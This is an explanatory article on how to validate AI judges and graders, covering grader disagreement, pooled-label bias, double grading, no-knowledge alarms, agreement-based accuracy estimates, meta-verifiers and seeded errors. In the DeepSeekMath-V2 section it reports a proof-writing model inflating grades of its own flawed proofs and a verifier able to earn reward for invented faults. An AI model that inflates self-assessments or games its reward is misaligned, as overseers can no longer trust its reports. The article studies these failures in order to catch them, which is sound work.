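Human graders can differ widely on harder questions. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 percent of grades fell within a point of the answer's average.

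### Who was right about 121 disputed proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three cheap open models to grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Each model read the problem, a reference solution and the proof, then gave 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models gave it at least 6. Human experts had graded the same proofs from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass.

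The rule's grade differed from the human expert's on 121 proofs. It passed 45 that the expert had failed and failed 76 that the expert had passed. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, re-grade 40 of the disputed proofs without showing it either grade.

| Dispute | Proofs re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | GPT-5.5 sided with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models passed, expert failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
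| Models failed, expert passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

Grayzel takes the 45 percent only as a sign that most of the disputes weren't clear-cut mistakes by the models. He doesn't count it as a victory for the cheap models, since GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert slightly more often. A second model's disagreement also doesn't prove that a human grade was doubtful. GPT-5.5 often based its decision on one technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. With 40 proofs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

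Many of the disputes came from the scale. In 32 of the 45 apparent false passes, the expert had given 4 or 5 points, which the models could not give. A model that rated a proof as mostly right but with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counted as a pass. The expert had given the other 13 proofs 3 points or fewer. GPT-5.5 used the same restricted scale, so even when it also failed a proof, it gave 0 or 1.

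There are two more reasons for caution. As a language model, GPT-5.5 may make some of the same errors as the models whose work it was reviewing. Re-grading only the disputes can raise a checker's measured accuracy but never lower it, because nobody looks for cases where the checker and the person made the same mistake.

This second effect can be large. Suppose a checker and a person are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. They are both wrong on about 4.5 percent of items and disagree on about 11 percent. A perfect adjudicator would side with the checker in half of the disputes, so the checker would appear to be right 94.5 percent of the time. Adjudicating a random sample of the items they agreed on would help correct this.

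### Pooled labels and an unfair comparison

Many benchmarks have several people rate each item and treat their median or majority rating as the right answer. Pooling ratings removes some human error, but it can also make a model look as good as a person when it isn't.

Suppose three people are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Their majority verdict is right 97.2 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time will agree with that majority on 83 percent of items, while any two of the people agree with each other on 82 percent. The model appears to match human agreement, although it is less accurate than every person on the panel. The fair comparison is with a fourth person as accurate as the other three, who would agree with the majority on about 88 percent of items.

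*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in software engineering benchmarks. The study reanalysed ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes). It compared each human rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

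| Quality rated (model) | People with one another | Model with the pooled label | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: why the code changed (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages: what changed (GPT-4) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries: adequacy of content (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

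In the first two rows, the model seems to beat people, but it falls short in the fairer comparison with a held-out person. That shortfall is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the model is worse. In the other two rows, the model is clearly worse.

He and colleagues then separated the commit messages by how much people agreed on them. Each message had six human ratings, on a five-point scale, of how well it explained the change. For half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. On these messages, people agreed with one another at 0.40. GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for a held-out person, but this difference could be due to chance.

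On messages that all six people rated the same, GPT-4 scored only 0.58. The human score on these messages is 1 by definition, which makes the comparison unfair. So He and colleagues held out one rater and used the other five to decide which messages were unanimous. The held-out rater scored 0.76, and GPT-4 was still significantly worse.

Choosing the disputed items introduces a bias. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out person by 0.43 in both Java and Python. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters to select the disputed items, that person also led, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. The items are selected because certain raters disagreed about them, so those raters are bound to agree poorly on them, and a rater who played no part in the selection, human or model, looks better by comparison.

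A model's lead on disputed items is therefore poor evidence that it judges better than people. Its failures on items that people agree on are more informative. If a checker disagrees with six people who all gave the same rating, the checker is probably wrong, but if the six were split, its rating may be as defensible as any of theirs.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.60 and 0.64 at judging how well commit messages explained the change, below GPT-4's 0.75. The newer models used a prompt that earlier researchers had selected with older models, which may have lowered their scores. He and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's individual scores and having people decide contested items.

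### The alternative annotator test

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a rule for deciding whether a model is close enough to human graders to replace one of them. It compares the model with each human grader in turn. Nagl and colleagues used the test for German law.

1. Several people and the model grade the same items.
2. The tester sets one person aside and measures how close that person's grade for each item is to the other people's grades. The tester does the same for the model's grade.
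3. The tester counts the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. Nagl and colleagues set ε at 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.20 for experts.
5. A significance test determines whether the model's share is reliably above the person's reduced share. If it is, the model wins against that person.
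6. The tester repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose a person and a model both graded 60 items. The model was closer to the other graders on 27, the person was closer on 21, and they tied on 12. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 39/60, or 65 percent, and the person's is 33/60, or 55 percent. With an allowance of 15 points, the model has to beat 40 percent. It exceeds that by 25 points, with a standard error of about 11.5 points, so it would probably win.

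If the numbers were reversed, the model would trail by 10 points. That is within the allowance, but only by 5 points, which chance could easily explain. So with few items, a model can fail even though it is good enough.

The test can also miss errors that the model shares with the human graders. If all the graders are too lenient, an equally lenient model can pass. Because the test measures only distance, it treats a grade 10 points too high the same as one 10 points too low. An operator worried about grade inflation needs to look at the signed gaps as well.

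### One judge, two kinds of author

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to 45 solutions to 15 legal exam problems. For each problem, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI, and one from a model. Three people from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin, and the problem's author also graded it. The main model judge was GPT-5.4-mini.

By the usual statistics, the judge appeared to agree well with the blind reviewers. Its average score was within 0.01 points of theirs on a 100-point scale. Its score for a solution typically differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, while the highest and lowest of the three human scores were 23.9 points apart on average.

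The alternative annotator test gave a less reassuring result. In one version, the task author's grade was the only reference, and the test measured whether the judge came as close to it as each blind reviewer did. The judge won against 60 percent of the reviewers on human-written solutions, which was enough to pass, but against none of them on model-written solutions. Nagl and colleagues report a similar drop for all six models they tried as judges.

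The samples are too small for either result to be conclusive. There were only 15 model-written solutions, so each of the five reviewers graded about nine on average, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items per person. A judge as good as the reviewers could easily have failed on so few. The pass is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the main judge's share of wins ran from 15 to 95 percent. Still, the judge also looked weaker on the model-written solutions by another measure. Its correlation with the blind reviewers was 0.76, but only 0.64 on those solutions.

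A team should therefore validate a checker on the kind of work it will grade. Model-written work is not always harder to grade, since Mao and colleagues found that graders did better on mathematics answers by other models.

The ranking of judges can change even between benchmarks in the same subject. When Grayzel tested the three proof judges on a second set of proofs, also written by language models, their ranking reversed. Gemma rose from the lowest kappa (0.60) to the highest (0.73), and DeepSeek fell from the highest (0.72) to the lowest (0.61), so a team that chose its checker using the first set would have picked the worst of the three for the second. The strictest rule passed 78 percent of the good proofs in the first set but only 59 percent in the second.

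### Standards that change during grading

Human labels can also go out of date while people are producing them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes "criteria drift" among developers who graded a model's outputs to build automatic checks. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen.

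Suppose a teacher starts by accepting any correct explanation. After 40 answers, the teacher notices that many students copy the textbook and starts requiring an example in the student's own words. The first 40 labels and the next 40 follow different rules. A checker that applies the new rule perfectly will disagree with many early labels, and the teacher may conclude that the checker is too strict.

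Drift may improve the standard, so the practical answer is to let people revise the rubric on a trial batch, then freeze it before they grade the items that will test the checker. Having them re-grade a few early items at the end, without seeing their first grades, would show whether their standards changed anyway.

### What Google recommends

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the three-part guidance on auditing model judges that Google published in October 2026.

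- **Stability.** Teams should score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Human validation.** Teams should compare the judge with human experts using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.
- **Several judges.** Separate judges should score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise every score. Teams should also run at least two different models and watch for disagreement.

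Microsoft recommends nearly the same checks, namely agreement with people, consistency between runs and agreement between models. According to Lagonsin, Google says that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review. This early warning is useful, but it can't replace comparison with people, which is the only one of the three checks that can reveal a bias that is stable from run to run and shared between models.

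To check the quality of human labels, Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends measuring how well the human experts agree with one another and aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61. Fixed targets like this need care, because kappa depends on how common bad work is. If half of the work is bad, two independent raters who are each right 90 percent of the time have a kappa of 0.64 and meet the target. If only 7.5 percent is bad, the same raters have a kappa of 0.33 and miss it, although they are just as accurate.

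Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the judge's prompt on labelled examples, then testing it on new inputs. Otherwise, a team may only learn that the prompt fits the examples used to refine it. Part 2 suggests taking examples for the test set from real use where possible and having people write a reason beside each label.

Written reasons can reveal when a checker reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes a system at Netflix in which one model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title and another, the judge, passes or blocks them. A third model compares the judge's reasons for blocking an explanation with reasons that people wrote. People also re-grade about 300 explanations a week, and the judge is adjusted if it has drifted. A model can propose changes to the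 rubric, but a person has to approve them. The Netflix blog post that FORSMILE summarises gives no figures for results such as increased viewing, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

### A protocol for blind double grading

A team can combine these lessons in a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Take a random sample of current work.** It should include every important source, such as students, older models and the newest model. If bad work is rare, the team can add extra items that the checker failed and give them less weight in the results.
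2. **Settle the rubric on separate items.** The people and the checker should use the same rubric and the same scale.
3. **Have two people grade each item independently.** They should not see each other's grades, the checker's verdict or the author's identity. Each writes a short reason.
4. **Send disputes to a third person.** This includes items on which the two people disagree and items on which they agree with each other but not with the checker. The adjudicator should grade blind first, and may declare the question faulty or the answer truly debatable.
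5. **Adjudicate some undisputed items too.** A random sample of these helps to reveal mistakes that the checker and both people share.
6. **Report false passes and false fails separately.** Each rate needs a margin of error, and the team should break the results down by source and by whether the first two people agreed.

Double grading is expensive, but a single person's labels can be nearly useless for measuring false passes. The table uses the earlier example of a perfect checker and 1,000 items, 75 of them bad. Its assumptions are that each ordinary grader is right 90 percent of the time, that errors are independent, and that the third person sees only the items on which the first two disagree.

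| Reference | Wrong labels | Perfect checker's apparent false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 58% |
| Two people, with an equally accurate adjudicator | 2.8% | 26% |
| Two people, with an adjudicator who is always right | 1% | 11% |

Even the best of these references makes a perfect checker look faulty, so the fourth step also sends the adjudicator the cases where the checker disagrees with both people. In this example, an adjudicator who is always right would then find that every apparent false pass was correct. Latent-class models instead estimate the error rates of people and checkers together, without treating either as correct.

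The sample also has to contain enough bad work. If the true false-pass rate is 20 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 bad items. If 7.5 percent of the work is bad, a random sample would need roughly 820 items to include that many, so adding items that the checker failed can save a lot of grading.

Reporting a checker's false passes and false failures separately shows what it is good for, and the pass-rate correction needs both rates. Grayzel's strictest rule agreed with the experts on 87.9 percent of proofs. If the expert grades are correct, the rule passed 6.8 percent of the bad proofs and failed 22.3 percent of the good ones. Used to check a lenient grader, it would catch most of the bad proofs that the grader passed, but it would also flag more than a fifth of the good ones.

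## Testing the checker without an answer key

Blind double grading needs people who can grade the work, but they may not have time, or the work may be too hard for the available experts. A team could test the checker with a second one, but the second would then need testing too, and so on. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* calls this the problem of "infinite monitoring chains".

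Adding another model to the chain helps little if it has no new evidence. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge without an answer key as a second solver, which solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. Its only basis for judging is therefore its own ability to solve the problem. This account applies only to questions with a single right answer, but the difficulty also occurs in open-ended work. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI agents judged code that converts neuroscience data between formats. With an expert's solution to compare against, the agents' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on sound and on faulty work) reached 76 percent. Without one, they did only slightly better than chance.

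Four methods try to stop the regress without trusted grades for the work in question. Each relies on an assumption instead.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No-knowledge alarm | The work has one correct set of verdicts | At least one judge falls below a required accuracy |
| Accuracy from agreement | Judges err independently and do better than chance | An estimate of each judge's accuracy |
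| Trained meta-verifier | Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one | Whether the reported faults are real |
| Seeded errors | Planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones | The share of faults the checker misses |

### The no-knowledge alarm

If two judges disagree about an answer, they can't both be right. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm applies this logic to a whole batch of answers. The operator sets a required accuracy, for example that each judge must be right on more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones. The alarm then checks every possible answer key. If no key would let all the judges meet the requirement, at least one judge must have failed it.

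Suppose two judges grade the same ten answers. Judge A passes nine and fails one, while judge B passes two and fails eight.

1. Judge A failed one answer, so it caught at most one bad answer. If the batch contained two or more, A caught no more than half of them. A can therefore meet the requirement only if there is at most one bad answer.
2. Judge B passed two answers, so it recognised at most two good ones. B can meet the requirement only if there are at most three good answers.
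3. One bad answer and three good ones make four, but the batch has ten. No answer key works for both judges, so the alarm fires.

For pass/fail grades, the earlier pass-rate formula simplifies the check. Suppose a share θ of the work is good and a judge is right on at least a share *x* of both the good and the bad work. Its pass rate must then lie between *x*θ and *x*θ + (1 − *x*). This range is 1 − *x* wide whatever θ is, so two judges that both meet the requirement can't have pass rates more than 1 − *x* apart. The alarm therefore goes off when the gap exceeds 50 percentage points if the required accuracy is 50 percent, or 10 points if it is 90 percent.

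*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) tests this on three models that graded 281 arithmetic answers by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The last two columns use the answer key, which the alarm didn't have.

| Judge | Answers it failed | Wrong answers it caught (of 237) | Correct answers it passed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 98% |
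| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 48% |

With a required accuracy of 50 percent, only the pairing of Mistral Large with GPT-4 Turbo set off the alarm. Their pass rates differed by 74 points, and both models were indeed below the requirement. Mistral Large and Claude Haiku did not set it off, because their pass rates were only 42 points apart. A team with just those two judges would have had no warning that one of them was passing 89 percent of the wrong answers.

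### Twenty-five comparisons from MT-Bench

The alarm also works with more than two possible verdicts. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) demonstrated it on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, where a judge can prefer the first response, prefer the second or call a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. *No-Knowledge Alarms* reports that their verdicts set off the alarm at a required accuracy of 50 percent on each verdict, and the later paper reports that any requirement above 46 percent would set it off.

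The published counts don't support either figure. The table shows one possible answer key that lets both judges do better than that.

| Verdict | Panel gave it | GPT-4 gave it | Correct in this key | Panel right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response better | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second response better | 10 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

This key is also consistent with the published counts of how the two judges' verdicts matched up. Under it, each judge is right at least two-thirds of the time on every verdict, so the alarm cannot go off at a 50 percent requirement, only at one above two-thirds. For both judges to exceed two-thirds, the key could contain at most five wins for the first response, 14 for the second and four ties. Those add up to 23, so no key covering all 25 comparisons in the test would let both judges exceed that level.

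Measured against the majority of human experts, each judge fell below 50 percent accuracy on one verdict. The panel chose the first response in only one of the four cases where the experts preferred it, and GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties. The alarm therefore misses a real failure when set at 50 percent. The mistake is in the demonstration, not the underlying logic, but anyone using the method should check its output with a simple count like the one above.

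### Why the alarm can't identify the faulty judge

The alarm never fires falsely as long as a correct answer key exists. If every judge met the requirement, the true key would be among those the alarm considered, so the alarm would not fire. But if a question is faulty, or good experts could reasonably disagree on it, the alarm can fire even when nothing is wrong with the judges. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this limit and treats the answer key as open to doubt.

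When the alarm fires, it also doesn't show which judge to distrust. In the ten-answer example, judge A has done well and judge B badly if all ten answers are good, and the reverse is true if all ten are bad. Deciding between these cases requires outside evidence, such as an expert's verdict on a few of the answers.

The most serious limit on using the alarm to detect inflation is that it never goes off when judges agree. If two judges pass all ten answers, both would be perfectly accurate if every answer were good, so the alarm stays off even if all ten are bad. Measures of uncertainty based on split votes have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a unanimous panel gets an uncertainty score of zero whether it is right or wrong.

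The alarm described so far uses only each judge's totals. A stricter version also uses the verdicts on each answer. Suppose two judges each pass five of the ten answers but never agree. Their pass rates are equal, so the simple alarm doesn't go off. But one of the two must be wrong on each answer, so they can't both be right more than half the time, and the stricter version would detect this.

The same reasoning limits how accurate human labels can be. MT-Bench's experts agreed on about 80 percent of comparisons. Each disagreement includes at least one error, so two experts who disagree on 20 percent of items can't be more than 90 percent accurate on average. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should publish such a limit with it, which would take almost no extra work.

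### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have also tried to estimate how accurate each judge is, which is more useful than an alarm but requires stronger assumptions. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. In its usual form, the method starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as the truth and calculates each judge's error rates against it. It then revises the estimated verdict on each item, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

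With three judges and pass/fail verdicts, a simple formula can replace the repeated steps. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, started from the fact that two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates and $a_{12}$ the share of items on which they agree. If their errors are independent,

$$a_{12}=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)+e_1e_2,$$

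which rearranges to

$$2a_{12}-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. The solution for the first judge is

$$e_1=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}\right).$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. For judge 1, the fraction under the root is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, and its root is 0.8. Judge 1's error rate is therefore 10 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent for judge 2 and 30 percent for judge 3.

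The formula works only if the judges do better than chance. Three judges that were *wrong* on 90, 80 and 70 percent of items would agree with one another exactly as often as these three, so you can't tell the two cases apart from agreement alone.

Independence matters even more. In the table, three equally accurate judges grade the same work, and the last column gives the formula's result for each pair's agreement rate. The second row uses the average error correlation behind Kohli's "two effective votes".

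| How the judges err | True accuracy | Agreement of each pair | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| With a correlation of 0.39 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| All pass the same 20% of the work, which is polished but wrong, and err independently on 5% of the rest | 76% | 92% | 96% |
| Never fail good work, but each passes 40% of bad work, and half of the work is bad | 80% | 76% | 86% |

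In the third row, the worst case for inflation, the judges make almost all their errors together, so their agreement looks like accuracy. The estimated error rate is 4 percent, but the true rate is 24 percent, and no figure in the calculation looks odd.

The last row shows a subtler fault, which Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues found in the derivation. These judges decide independently on each bad answer, but the formula still overestimates their accuracy. It multiplies their overall error rates, which is valid only if they are equally likely to err on good and bad answers, and lenient judges err only on bad ones.

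Platanios and colleagues knew that errors are often not independent. They tested the formula on three programs that decided whether a phrase named, for example, a river or a disease. Each program used different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that appeared near the phrase. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 points on average, and some were impossible values. Among the four programs in the full dataset, pairs made the same errors roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

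The improved method selects, from all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, the ones that make the errors as close to independent as possible. With the four programs and about 20,000 examples for each of 15 categories, its estimates were off by 0.5 points on average, and it ranked the programs correctly in every category. On a second dataset, which involved brain scans, it was off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. These are good results, but because the method selects the explanation with the least shared error, it will estimate an error rate of zero if all the judges make exactly the same mistakes.

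Other methods estimate false passes and false fails separately, which avoids the fault in the last row of the table. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses one from medicine, where researchers often must assess a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. Two judges grade two batches that contain different shares of good work. Each batch gives three independent counts, so there are six equations for six unknowns, which are two error rates for each judge and the share of good work in each batch. In its basic form, this method also needs the judges to err independently and each judge's error rates to be the same in both batches.

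### Agreement methods on language-model judges

Tests on language-model judges give mixed results. Zhao and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to combine the verdicts of their panels of small models and compared it with a simple majority vote on six datasets. Dawid–Skene was 3 to 11 points more accurate on three of them and slightly worse on a fourth. On the other two, which involved choosing the better or the safer of two answers, it scored about 55 percent, compared with 70 percent for the majority vote. Someone without labels couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

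Using judges from different model families doesn't solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that both mixed panels and single-model panels were less accurate than expected if the judges' errors were independent.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, published a newer method in December for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. It estimates how well each judge distinguishes good items from bad ones and how generously that judge rates. Because it treats the ratings as ordered, it has fewer quantities to estimate than Dawid–Skene and needs fewer items. On three benchmarks, its combined scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those from the other combining methods Ahn compared.

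AGORA can adjust for one judge being more lenient than the others, but not for all of them being lenient. It sets the average quality of the items to zero, so it measures quality only relative to the rest of the batch. To return to the original scale, it averages the ratings it would expect from the same judges. If every judge rates every item a point too high, the final scores will also be about a point too high. Ahn's main test wouldn't detect this, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change rank correlation. The method also assumes that only an item's quality makes the judges' ratings rise and fall together.

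Agreement methods are best for ranking judges or finding an obviously weak one. To estimate inflation, an operator still needs a few trusted grades or a judge with different evidence.

### A trained meta-verifier

A checker usually gives reasons for its verdict, and checking those reasons may be easier than grading the work again. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system with three roles to train a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs.

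- The **generator** writes a proof.
- The **verifier** reads the problem, the proof and a rubric, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.
- The **meta-verifier** reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's report. It decides whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score.

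Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematical experts had scored. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. A verifier could therefore get the full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the faults it listed didn't exist.

To close the loophole, experts also graded the verifier's reports. The team trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The table shows the effect for a proof that an expert scored 0, assuming the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

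| Verifier's report | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's grade | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, with no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After this training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back for testing. The verifier had been trained to get high scores from this same meta-verifier, so part of the rise may come from learning what it scores highly rather than from writing better reports. Independent expert grades would have settled this, but the paper gives none for this comparison.

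### Invented faults and missed faults

The last row of the table matters most for inflated grades. The verifier missed a fatal flaw and gave the proof full marks, yet the meta-verifier approved its report. This is deliberate, as the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept a report that finds no faults "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. It also needn't solve the problem or decide whether the proof is right.

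The meta-verifier therefore guards against invented faults, which make grades too low, but not missed ones, which make them too high. In the table, only the expert's score prevents the verifier from earning a reward for its false pass. Consistent with this, the verifier's reports improved, but its scores were no more accurate than before.

This kind of meta-verifier would help with a checker that raises too many false alarms, like the school graders that failed so much good work, but it would do little about one that passes bad work.

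Missed faults became a bigger concern when the team stopped using expert scores. As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
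3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If the system confirms no fault in any analysis, the proof receives a 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose eight analyses produce two scores of 0, one of 0.5 and five of 1, and the system requires two valid analyses. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that gave a 0, the label is 0, even though most analyses found nothing wrong. This resembles a minority veto with an extra check on each objection. With that check, the system can run many analyses without rejecting a good proof over one invented fault.

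The system guards against missed faults by analysing each proof repeatedly. If each analysis has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular flaw and the analyses are independent, eight of them will all miss it 17 percent of the time, and 64 will all miss it less than once in a million. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't help. The proof will get a 1, the default label when the system confirms no fault. The next verifier trains on that label and may learn the same mistake.

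In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures, so the false-pass rate is unknown.

The best evidence that the verifier misses few serious faults comes from competition problems. Experts marked the system's highest-scoring proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. They found fully correct proofs for five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam, a university contest. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 verifications. For the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. However, the sample is small, and the problems have short, well-defined solutions.

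The team also used the meta-verifier to train the generator not to inflate its own grades. When asked to write and assess a proof in one pass, the generator tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. In later training, 76 percent of the reward came from the proof's score and 24 percent from the accuracy of the self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 by rating it accurately, but earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

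### Planting known errors

Seeded errors directly measure how often a checker misses faults. A tester adds known faults to some of the work and counts how many the checker finds. The added faults serve as a small answer key even when nobody can grade the rest of the work.

A tester can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults the checker missed. Suppose the tester plants 20 faults in a batch. The checker finds 15 of them, or 75 percent, along with 30 real faults that a person confirms. If the checker finds real faults at the same rate, the batch contained 40 real faults (30 / 0.75), and the checker missed ten of them.

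This estimate is rough. With 15 of 20 planted faults found, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 51 to 91 percent, which would mean 33 to 59 real faults. Planting more faults narrows the range but makes more work for the tester.

The tester should give the checker both the altered work and the original, in separate runs, and compare its verdicts, because a harsh checker might fail the original too. If the checker fails 80 percent of the altered answers and 30 percent of the originals, the planted faults explain only the extra 50 points. Better still, the tester can require the checker to name the planted fault.

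A tester can also plant changes that shouldn't affect the grade. Zhao and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 had altered by adding either emojis and formatting or a fake citation, without changing whether the content was correct. On a scale from 1 to 10, the emojis and formatting moved the judges' average score by about 0.5 points, and the fake citation moved it by about 0.3. CARE, their method for removing shared biases, reduced these shifts to about 0.4 and 0.2. The figures don't show whether the scores rose or fell, so they measure sensitivity to appearance, not inflation. A strict judge might also have good reason to lower a score for a fake citation.

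### When planted errors are too easy

The main weakness of seeding is that artificial faults may be easier to find than real ones. A tester who swaps a number or deletes a step creates a local error. Real errors are often spread through an argument, or come from a misunderstanding that makes every later step look consistent. If the checker in the example finds 75 percent of planted faults but only 40 percent of real ones, then the 30 real faults it found imply a total of 75, and it missed 45 rather than the ten that the planted faults would suggest.

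An overall catch rate can also hide a weakness on one type of error. The auditor of research packages caught most of the planted errors but missed most of one type. Testers should report the catch rate for each type and, if they can, weight the types by how often they occur in real work.

The problem gets worse when models write or filter the faults, as with the school graders' synthetic test cases, because models tend to leave out the errors they can't detect.

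Real mistakes that the checker once missed make better test material. When a user complaint, a failed experiment or a later review exposes an inflated grade, the operator can save the faulty work and mix it, or a close variation, into future batches. This collection still omits errors that nobody has discovered, so the checker may have more blind spots than the test reveals, even if its catch rate is high.
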